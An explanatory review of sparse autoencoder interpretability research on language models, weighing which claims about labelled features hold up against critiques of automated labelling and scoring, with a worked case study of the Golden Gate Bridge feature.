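# Which headline claims about sparse autoencoder features have held up against critiques of automated interpretation

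## What the studies found and what they claimed

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can understand, called features. In 2023 and 2024, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI reported that SAEs had split the activity of their language models into thousands and then millions of features, many of which seemed to stand for something recognisable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a bug in a piece of code, flattery or deception. Nobody can review millions of features by hand, so the researchers had other language models write many of the labels describing them and grade how well the labels fit. This is called automated interpretation, and critics have since questioned what its grades show. How much their objections matter depends on the claim being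 made about features. The studies made several, some firmly and some with heavy reservations, and readers added others.

### Activations, superposition and the autoencoder

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Each list can be thought of as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers connected by a *residual stream*, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds its output to. Some of the layers are MLP blocks, which consist of simple units called neurons that each produce one number.

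Trying to understand a model by looking at its neurons one at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it has many meanings. The "monosemanticity" in the paper's title refers to the opposite property, having only one meaning.

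The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A layer with *n* neurons may represent many more than *n* concepts if each concept has its own direction, a weighted mixture of neurons. Only *n* directions can be exactly at right angles in *n* dimensions, but when *n* is large, far more can be nearly at right angles, and concepts on such directions interfere with each other only a little. Superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that a given token involves few of the concepts a model represents, so interfering concepts rarely occur together. Anthropic had produced superposition in toy networks, but it is still a hypothesis about large models, and it assumes another hypothesis, that models represent concepts as directions.

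Anthropic tried to train a model without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a toy example, in which a single neuron is either on or off and there are four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but has to split its probability among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training will therefore favour the neuron with two meanings, because it gives a lower loss.

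The remaining option was to decompose the activations after training. The SAE is a version of dictionary learning, an older family of methods that reconstruct data as weighted sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic algorithms and chose the SAE partly because it can handle billions of data points. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover structure that the model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE has much the same architecture as one of the model's own MLP layers.

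An SAE has two halves. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, define the first half, the encoder, by a formula that in lighter notation reads

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

In words: to find how strongly feature *i* is active, take a weighted sum of the model's activations **x**, add a constant, and replace any negative result with zero. The second half, the decoder, is

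$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The reconstruction is a constant vector **c** plus the direction **d** of every active feature, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Training then adjusts all the weights to lower the loss

$$L = \mathrm{mean}\left(|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\,|\mathbf{d}_i|\right)$$

which is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a charge, set by λ, on the total amount of feature activation. The charge pushes most features to zero on any given token. It includes the length of each feature's direction because an SAE could otherwise shrink the activations, lengthen the directions to match, and escape the charge without becoming any sparser.

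This loss measures how well a few features at a time rebuild the activations, and it has no term for what the features mean. An SAE can therefore score well without learning anything of interest. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, the paper behind OpenAI's results, that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token would reconstruct perfectly by having an entry for every possible vector, but would have no structure worth studying. Templeton and colleagues call their loss a proxy for interpretability and say that they do not know what the true objective would be. A person or a language model assigns meaning to a feature only after training, by reading text on which it is active and writing a label.

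### From one layer to GPT-4

In the first of the three studies that made SAEs famous, Bricken and colleagues worked with a very small model, a one-layer transformer whose MLP block has 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from that block, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features, and examined one with 4,096 most closely. Of its features, 168 were *dead*, meaning inactive on all of 100 million examples, and another 292 were active less than once in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. The researchers excluded both groups from their analyses. When they replaced the real MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the block provides. Hoagy Cunningham and others, working in parallel, found similar features in a six-layer model.

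When Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* on May 21, 2024, it was still unclear whether these results would hold for a commercial model. (The paper reached the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026.) Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model, in the version then in public use. They took activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because the stream is narrower than the MLP layers and so takes less compute to work with, and partly because they expected to find abstract concepts in the middle. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may lie outside the features.

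The headline feature counts include dead features, which Templeton and colleagues define as those that stay inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features in the smallest SAE were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live features out of 34 million. Dead features waste computation and inflate the count, but they do not make the labels of the other features worse.

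Even 12 million features were too few. Claude can list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it occurs in the training text. The researchers estimate that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live features. They believe they are probably orders of magnitude short of a full set, and that collecting one from every layer would take more computing power than training Claude did. Another limitation is that the SAEs were trained on plain text, with no images and none of the dialogue format in which people use Claude. Some features still responded to pictures of the things their labels named, which the researchers took as an encouraging sign.

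OpenAI followed sixteen days later with an SAE of 16 million features for GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens' worth of activations from a point five-sixths of the way through the model. Gao and colleagues changed the encoder to

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{pre}})\right)$$

This version computes all the feature activations, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero. Since *k* fixes the sparsity directly, the loss no longer needs the penalty on activation, which also made every active feature look weaker than it should. With two other changes to the training, only 7% of the features died. OpenAI's SAE had half as many features in total as Anthropic's largest, but more live ones, roughly 15 million.

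How much of GPT-4 did it capture? Gao and colleagues substituted the reconstruction for the real residual stream and measured how well the model still predicted text. A common yardstick compares the result with the damage done by setting the activations to zero, and on that yardstick the SAE scored 98.2%. They distrust the figure, because zeroing the residual stream ruins a model so completely that even a poor reconstruction looks good beside it. Their preferred measure is the amount of training that would produce an equally good model from scratch, and there the answer was 10% of the computation that went into GPT-4's pretraining. Both numbers describe the same SAE. (The 79% for the one-layer model also uses zeroing as its reference point, though zeroing one MLP block does less damage than zeroing the whole stream.)

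### Six claims in one

"SAEs find interpretable features in language models" is a fair short summary of all three studies. It can mean at least six things:

1. A feature's label fits the inputs on which the feature is most strongly active.
2. The label fits whenever the feature is active, strongly or weakly.
3. Randomly chosen features are more interpretable than the model's neurons.
4. The features are the model's own units, and not just a convenient way for people to describe it.
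5. Intervening on a feature changes the model's output in the way the label predicts.
6. Features with labels such as "deception" or "unsafe code" are useful for making models safe.

A label could perfectly describe the twenty examples that activate a feature most strongly but have little to do with the other ten thousand. Even a feature with a perfect label could be useless for detecting when a model's output is deceptive.

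Anthropic's researchers most firmly defend the claim that SAE features are more interpretable than neurons. Bricken and colleagues call it the most important claim of their paper and support it with both automated and human grades. One author scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where he considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, and the median neuron scored 0 because he could not even guess what it represented. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues had another Claude model grade 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and the features again scored much higher. They also checked whether the SAE had simply rediscovered neurons, and for 82% of the features they examined, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. But neurons are a low standard for comparison, so a feature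 can be more interpretable than a neuron and still have a mediocre label.

The researchers also claim that labels fit the strongest activations, and most of the evidence displayed in *Scaling Monosemanticity* concerns those activations. The examples beside each feature come from the twenty inputs that activate it most, though readers of the web version could click to see a random sample. For four features, chosen because their meanings were straightforward, Templeton and colleagues had a model grade how well the label fit about a thousand activations each, across the whole range of strengths. They report that the label fits less well as the activation weakens.

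"Scaling Monosemanticity" treats weak activations as a minor concern because the largest activations have the most influence on what the model does. That argument is weaker for Claude than for a one-layer model, where a feature acts on the output almost linearly and a bigger activation therefore has a bigger effect. Bricken and colleagues had conceded that for larger models the case rests on conjecture and "doesn't have a watertight argument". They had also warned that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when one inspects only their top examples. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did not claim that labels fit throughout for GPT-4, and they write that a large fraction of the random activations they looked at are not yet adequately monosemantic.

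In *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, the programmer and blogger Willison summarized Anthropic's result as the extraction of "millions of understandable features". Anthropic had extracted millions of features, but had graded a hundred random ones for the comparison with neurons. The mistake is easy to make because the paper lists as a key result that SAEs "produce interpretable features for large models", without giving the share that are interpretable. OpenAI's announcement of its GPT-4 work, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), is more careful. It describes "16 million oft-interpretable patterns" and plainly admits that many features activate with no clear pattern.

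The researchers were cautious about whether the features belong to the model, but their wording was less careful. Bricken and colleagues take "an agnostic position" on the question, adding that similar features in a second model suggest some existence beyond a single one. They do conjecture that there is an ideal set of "true features" which an unlimited dictionary would return. Templeton and colleagues introduce their method with the words "if one believes these hypotheses" and grant that superposition has had little testing. But they use the word "feature" both for a concept that the network represents as a direction and for a unit inside the SAE, so readers can easily mistake a statement about SAE units for a discovery about the network. They question this framing once, when they say they are nowhere near finding all the features that exist in Sonnet and wonder in brackets whether that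 is even the right way to think about it. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found a hint that it may not be. The reconstruction error of their SAEs followed a curve that fits much better if one assumes a minimum error that no number of extra features would remove, and they suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure. The Decoder left all this uncertainty out of its headline, *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 "thinks" in human-understandable concepts*, though OpenAI had invited such a headline with its own title about extracting concepts.

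Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic *steered* Claude by fixing a feature at an artificially high or low value while the model ran, then observed what it wrote. They call the results compelling evidence that their labels match the way the model uses the features. This reasoning is sound up to a point. An SAE is trained only on activations, not on the model's output, so nothing in its training guarantees that a label written from the activations will also predict the effect of turning the feature up. However, most of their examples use settings from two to twenty times the highest activation the model had produced by itself in their data. They acknowledge that a feature's effect might not match when it is active, but report that they had not seen such a mismatch.

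Of the headline claims, usefulness for safety is the one whose reputation differs most from what the papers say. Templeton and colleagues report features for unsafe code, bias, sycophancy, deception and dangerous content, which they call "safety-relevant". By this they mean only that the features are plausibly connected to ways in which AI systems cause harm. They warn more than once against reading much into the existence of such features, since knowing about lies is different from telling them, and they state that the work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety". OpenAI hoped its features would help people monitor and steer models, and planned to test this. It also hoped interpretability might one day give strong assurances about a model's behaviour. The Decoder, reporting on the same announcement, wrote that the results "can help humans better understand the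 safety and robustness of AI models".

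## How automated labels are written and scored, and what the scores miss

In May 2023, before the SAE studies, OpenAI researchers published the procedure for labelling features automatically, which they had designed for neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write and then grade a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. Most of the labels scored poorly. In its summary of the work, OpenAI reports that more than 1,000 neurons got labels scoring at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. SAE researchers later applied the procedure to features and changed the grading.

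### From activating text to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the pipeline that many later studies use. It has four steps:

1. Run the language model and its SAE over a large body of text, and record where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens.
2. Choose some passages on which the feature is active and show them to a language model, the *explainer*, which writes a label. Here the explainer saw 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed.
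3. Give the label to a model called the *scorer*, along with other passages but without their activations, and ask it where the feature should be active.
4. Compare the answers with the real activations and compute a score.

The same model can serve as both explainer and scorer. A feature that never activates on the chosen text gets no label. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features were never active on the 10 million tokens, compared with only 1% on a text collection closer to the SAE's training data. The passages are also too short to show any pattern that spans more than 32 tokens.

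Scoring costs more than labelling, which helps explain why the tests are small. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $5 to label 540 features and $45 to score the labels, with 100 test passages per feature.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues graded their labels by *simulation*. The scorer reads the label and predicts how active the neuron will be on every token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the real activations *a* and the predicted ones *â*, over all tokens *t*:

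$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

The bars stand for averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and around 0 if the two are unrelated. Each neuron's score came from ten passages, five that activate it most strongly and five random ones.

Paulo and colleagues argue that this is the wrong emphasis for SAEs. A feature is off almost everywhere, so most of what there is to predict is whether it is on at all. They therefore treat a label as a yes-or-no test. In *detection*, the scorer reads the label and five passages at a time, and decides which passages activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, the passages come with some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the marks are on the right tokens. For both, one can compute the balanced accuracy:

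$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac12\left(\text{share of activating examples accepted} + \text{share of other examples rejected}\right)$$

Guessing gives 0.5. Paulo and colleagues test each label on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the feature's range of activations, and on 100 others. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, they estimate that 100,000 features cost about $590 for detection and $680 for fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper of two ways to run simulation. (For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues used none of the three, and had a model rate the fit between label and text from 0 to 3.)

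The three scores can differ widely for the same label because they measure different things. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled as web addresses containing query parameters, which scores 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. A scorer can easily recognise that the marked tokens belong to a web address, but the label doesn't help it predict which part of the address activates the feature. Another feature, labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information, scores 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The label picks out the right kind of token, typically "is", but many English sentences seem to contain such a verb, so the label does little to identify the ones that activate the feature.

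### A worked example of base rates

A label can have high balanced accuracy even if its feature is inactive on nearly all the tokens that a scorer accepts using that label. Suppose, as an invented example, that the scorer accepts 95% of the tokens on which the feature is active and wrongly accepts 5% of the rest. The label's balanced accuracy is then (0.95 + 0.95)/2 = 0.95. If the feature is active on one token in 100,000, then in 10 million tokens the scorer would correctly accept about 95 and wrongly accept about 500,000.

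| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Tokens the scorer accepts | 95 | 499,995 |

The scorer accepts 500,090 tokens, and 95 of them are real activations. That is about 0.02%.

A feature's *specificity* is how often the labelled concept is present when the feature is active, and its *sensitivity* is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. If the scorer applies the label correctly, the feature in the example has a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 0.02%. So a feature could be labelled "deception", score 0.95, and be inactive on almost all deceptive text.

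The invented rate is low but not absurd. Paulo and colleagues report that activating passages make up less than 0.01% of the total for each feature, and even at 0.01%, only 0.2% of the scorer's picks would be correct. Testing on a hundred inactive examples can't rule out this problem. With a much better label, the scorer might wrongly accept only one inactive token in 1,000. It would then have about a 90% chance of making no mistakes on a hundred inactive examples, yet fewer than 1% of its picks in the text above would be real activations.

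### Top examples and easy examples

A label also depends on which passages the explainer sees. For more than 500 features, Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from a feature's strongest activations with labels written from its whole range of activations. On average, the labels from the strongest activations scored worse. With them, the scorer was better at rejecting passages that don't activate the feature, but it missed more of the passages that do, especially those that activate it weakly. One such label described "the concept of a buffer", meaning something that separates or protects. The feature also activated on "buff" and on the television series *Buffy*, and a label that included those raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93.

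Showing the explainer examples from the whole activation range can make a label worse. Another feature got a clear label about food and leftovers from its top examples, with a detection score of 0.89. Given examples from the whole range, the explainer missed the pattern and wrote a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. In the buffer case, scoring only on strong activations would hide the difference, and some researchers still score this way. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o receives a feature's top-activating passages and returns the label and the grade together, so no weaker activation or inactive passage can count against the label. The grades were checked only against human annotators.

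The inactive passages are also often too easy, because random text seldom contains anything close to the labelled concept. If a feature responds to a word only in a certain context, but its label names only the word, the scorer will still correctly reject nearly all random passages, because few of them contain the word. Paulo and colleagues suggest testing labels on passages that activate a similar feature instead. They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels didn't distinguish between similar features.

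*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), a single-author preprint, found that a grader can pass some of these tests without seeing a label. Neuronpedia, a public website that displays SAE features with their labels and scores, cuts activating passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak falls on the ninth token 91% of the time. Chen tested a simple rule on 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, answering "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked. The rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had graded the same items while seeing the labels.

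Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to rebuild them from the pipeline's code and guess which version was used. If the marks on inactive passages were placed at random instead, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead would no longer be statistically clear. Another rule, which only counts the marks and does not depend on that guess, scores 0.969. Chen also found that the current version of Paulo and colleagues' software takes ten of its 50 test passages from the set already shown to the explainer.

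None of this proves that the scorers exploit the shortcut. Each scorer saw 11 activating passages whose ninth token had no mark, and still accepted nine or ten of them. Chen then cut new windows of text at random positions, which removes the cue, and tested 49 features by simulation. One commercial model's average score fell from 0.478 on the stored passages to 0.331 on the new ones, though the new windows were also longer and contained more random text. When Chen shuffled the labels among features, the score fell to 0.013, so the scorer does use the label. The ranking of features was also fairly similar on the stored and new passages. The absolute score is hard to trust, because a rule that ignores the label can match or beat it.

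### High scores on fresh tests

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether OpenAI's highest-scoring neuron labels hold up on new text. They drew 300 labels at random from about 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and write a sentence containing each one. They also searched a large corpus for words that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fit the label. Then they checked the sentences by hand and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

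On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the sentences that fit their labels, and the labels fit only 50% of the sentences on which the neurons were active. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two shares for each label, averaged 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so the real labels contain some information. But one neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on a sentence about Thursday and active on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 labels, those with higher GPT-4 scores did not do better on the new test (the correlation was −0.1). However, all the GPT-4 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect.

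Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen with the example of a neuron that is active on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the mistake shows up only if "2001" occurs in one of the five random passages used for scoring. If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance is about 0.5%.

They also tested whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. They copied the activations of selected neurons from one input into another and checked whether the model's answer changed to match the first input. In one task, for example, the model completed a comparison of two years. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Only the labels about numbers did better. Selecting neurons directly by how well their activity followed the concept worked far better than either method, so neurons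 that carried the concepts did exist.

These low figures are for neurons, many of which have several meanings that SAEs are supposed to separate, so the figures don't apply to SAE features. The score has the same weakness for SAE features, however, because the weakness comes from how the test samples text.

### Scores that change with the set-up

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, asked a more basic question: does a feature get the same score twice? They worked with SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features per experiment. They varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the label, one at a time. For each they computed the intraclass correlation,

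$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. The rest comes from the same feature scoring differently under different conditions. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. By the usual convention, anything under 0.5 is poor.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
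|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

(The first number is for Pythia, the second for Apertus.)

A different text collection may give a feature a different score for a good reason, for instance if the feature responds to computer code. A different random draw from the same collection has no such excuse, and it was enough to reshuffle the features almost completely. With simulation and detection, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random sets would. (A low ICC can also mean that the features differ little in quality to begin with, so that a small amount of noise decides their order.)

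Average scores were steadier, with Pythia's mean detection score staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. Comparing the average score of many features with that of many neurons is therefore much safer than trusting a single feature's score. Comparing types of SAE is risky even with averages, because the differences are so small. The type of SAE accounted for less than 7% of the variation in Pythia's simulation scores, while which examples were drawn accounted for 59%.

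When a paper reports only one score, the choice of scoring method can also affect which features look good. Paulo and colleagues graded 800 labels with several methods and found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. Two methods that take less compute, one based on text similarity and the other on how predictable the passages are, had correlations with simulation of 0.28 and 0.15.

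### Agreement with human judges

Automated scores follow human judgement fairly well. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 labels on about 700 passages, from 1 for a label unrelated to the text to 4 for one that describes the active tokens. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection and just over 0.3 for the two cheaper methods. They also found that labels written by Llama and Claude scored about as well as labels written by a person. Random labels score 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection, against medians of about 0.76 and 0.74 for real ones, so the scoring model is not simply answering yes to everything.

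This is good evidence that the scores separate sensible labels from nonsense. It is weaker evidence that a high-scoring label is right, because the human raters saw much the same information as the models. They judged whether a label fit the passage in front of them, so they would not notice if it also fit many passages on which the feature is inactive. It is also unclear which score to prefer. Fuzzing agreed best with the human raters, but van der Ben and colleagues found it the most sensitive to rewording the label.

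### Bad labels or bad features?

A low score can mean either that the explainer missed a pattern or that there was no pattern to find. Researchers can check which is true for an artificial feature, because they know its correct description. Singh et al. (2023), in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, built text modules with known descriptions, and their labelling method often recovered those descriptions. But the features an SAE learns have no known correct description to compare a label with.

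In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two kinds of failure apart by adding human judgement. DECODE is a visual tool that shows a researcher 20 passages that activate each feature, ranging from strong to weak activation, with labels from three explainers and three scores for each label. Three experts used it to judge around a hundred features each, and a classifier trained on those judgements sorted the rest of the 16,384 features in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B.

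| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| SAE failure: no coherent pattern in the passages | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| SAE failure: two features split one concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Explainer failure: label misses a pattern in spelling or form | 0.4% | 7% | 5% |
| Explainer failure: label misses the topic or tone | 4% | 1% | 4% |

If this is right, about half of the features have good labels, and better prompts for the explainer would fix the labels of fewer than one in ten. Most of the others are active on passages that have nothing obvious in common, which is a fault of the SAE rather than the label.

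These percentages are rough. To check them, one of the researchers used a language model to help make a reference set of the 233 features that at least one expert had judged by hand. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement across the categories, the experts' judgements scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier's only 0.23 to 0.29. Since the classifier sorted more than 99% of the features, its errors could change the percentages considerably. The classifier may do better on features outside the reference set, which consists largely of features that the tool had picked out as hard cases. Kim and colleagues also concede that some features with "no coherent pattern" may have several meanings, or may make sense only through their effect on the model's output.

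When Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with fixed thresholds that relied mostly on the scores, 58% of the reference-set features with no coherent pattern were classified as well explained. Relying on scores can therefore let through features that have no clear meaning, which is the error that matters most to anyone who wants to rely on the labels.

### Newer tests

Several researchers have since followed Huang and colleagues in proposing tests that start from the label instead of the activations. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a model uses the label to write five texts that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the first five produce a higher average activation than the other five. The test is lenient, since a label could pass even if the feature responds to only one of the first five texts, but it does detect labels unrelated to their features.

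*Semantic Regexes* (2025), which replaces free-form labels with a structured language, uses both detection and a test in which a model writes new texts from the label. The writing test catches labels that are too broad, because the model will write texts that don't activate the feature. Detection catches labels that are too narrow, because the scorer will reject passages that do activate it. Writing new texts also helps test labels for rare concepts, which seldom appear in random text. That rarity is why the hypothetical "2000 and 2001" label passed.

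Other proposals would keep the existing scores but report them more carefully. Van der Ben and colleagues want researchers to repeat the scoring under different conditions before attributing a difference to the SAE, and to publish the details of their pipeline. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best result possible without the label, and has worked out how to mark inactive passages so that the marks don't reveal which passages are inactive. Nobody has yet built or scored a test set marked this way.

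## Checking a label against every activation: the Golden Gate Bridge feature

Feature 34M/31164353, labeled "The Golden Gate Bridge", comes from the largest of Anthropic's three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. It is probably the most famous SAE feature, because Anthropic briefly released a public version of Claude with the feature amplified. It is also one of the four features whose activations Anthropic graded at every strength. That makes it a good test of the first two claims on the list, that a label fits a feature's strongest activations and that it fits the weak ones too.

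### Grades from 0 to 3

In the one-layer model, Anthropic's researchers had tested features for concepts such as Arabic script and DNA sequences, which a simple calculation can detect. No such calculation exists for the Golden Gate Bridge, because people can mention it in many ways. Templeton and colleagues therefore had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, read passages on which the feature was active and grade how well the label fit.

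| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | The label is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the active text |
| 2 | The label is loosely related to the active text, or related to what surrounds it |
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the active text |

The roughly 1,000 graded activations of each feature came from the SAE's training data, and the researchers checked some of the grades by hand. They then plotted how often each grade occurred at each activation strength.

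Where the bridge feature was strongly active, Opus consistently graded the label as fitting, and essentially all of the strongest activations were on references to the bridge. Grades were lower for weaker activations, which included other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. Weaker activations also received lower grades for the other three features, whose labels concern brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. The transit feature was weakly active on instructions about which holes to use when fitting mechanical parts.

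The first claim holds up well for the bridge feature. The result is hard to extend to other features, because the researchers picked four that would be easy to grade and say that these four are not representative. Almost any reader can tell whether a passage mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, but with a label like "deception", the grader might well be wrong about whether the concept is present.

### The median activation

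The second claim holds up much less well. Two weeks after the paper came out, Robert Aizi, who had worked on SAEs with his own team, argued in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) that the label fits only a small share of the feature's activations. He praised the work and agreed that the feature stands for the bridge when it is very active. But he estimated from the published plot that at least 90% of its activations, and perhaps as many as 99%, are much weaker. The median activation is one of these weak ones, where the text is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own grades.

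Aizi estimated his percentages from a graph by eye, and Templeton and colleagues give no count to check them against. Burget's *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) had already drawn a similar conclusion from Anthropic's plots, that only activations above a certain strength could be trusted and only a small fraction were that strong. Templeton and colleagues also acknowledge that very weak activations get low grades, but write that they are "not too concerned" about this. There is little doubt that the label fails to describe a large share of the feature's activations, though the size of that share is uncertain.

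An activation that Opus graded 0 is not necessarily noise, because Opus was grading the fit of one particular label. A passage about a different suspension bridge might earn a 0 or a 1 for "The Golden Gate Bridge" and a 3 for "famous bridges and landmarks". The broader label would fit more of the weak activations, but it would describe the strong ones poorly, since almost all of them are about one bridge. Perhaps no short label fits the whole range.

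Aizi also complains that the paper's presentation hides the problem. The researchers named the feature after its top examples, displayed those examples, and steered Claude with the feature at ten times its maximum activation. Their online feature browser also shows weaker examples, but samples them from evenly spaced bands of activation strength. If nine-tenths of all activations fall in the lowest band, the other bands all show examples from the remaining tenth, and a reader scrolling through the page will see the bridge far more often than it appears in the feature's typical activations. Aizi suggests printing the share of activations each band covers.

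### How much weak activations matter

Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the falling grades. Activation strength might represent Claude's confidence that a concept is present. Or the feature might be strongest for central examples of the concept and weaker for related ones, which would fit its activations on San Francisco landmarks. In either case, the label would be basically right, and weak activations would still reflect the same concept. The other explanations involve problems with the label or the method. The SAE may not separate concepts cleanly, features that are not quite at right angles may interfere with each other, or the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows up more clearly at low strengths. The paper has no experiment that distinguishes between these explanations.

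Their main defence is that weak activations have less effect on what the model does. This suggests weighting each activation by its strength instead of counting them all equally. Anthropic has done this itself in an evaluation on its interpretability team's website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, where the result for each example is weighted by how strongly the feature was active relative to its maximum.

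The choice of weighting can change the answer substantially. In an invented example, a feature has 1,000 activations. A hundred have strength 10, and all of those are on text about the bridge. The other 900 have strength 1, and 90 of those are on text about the bridge.

| How to count | About the bridge | Total | Share for which the label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every activation equally | 100 + 90 = 190 | 1,000 | 19% |
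| By strength | 1,000 + 90 = 1,090 | 1,900 | 57% |
| By the square of the strength | 10,000 + 90 = 10,090 | 10,900 | 93% |

Aizi's objection concerns the first row, and the reply about influence relies on something like the second. The third row matters for another point in the researchers' defence, that rounding weak activations down to zero improves the grades at the low end without adding much to the SAE's reconstruction error. (OpenAI's TopK encoder also discards weak activations.) But reconstruction error is a squared quantity. In the example, the weak activations make up 47% of the total strength but only about 8% of the total of squares, so deleting all of them would seem to do little harm by that measure. Joseph Bloom, an SAE researcher, similarly suggested in a comment on Burget's post that weak activations may contribute so little to the reconstruction that they are not a problem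 in practice.

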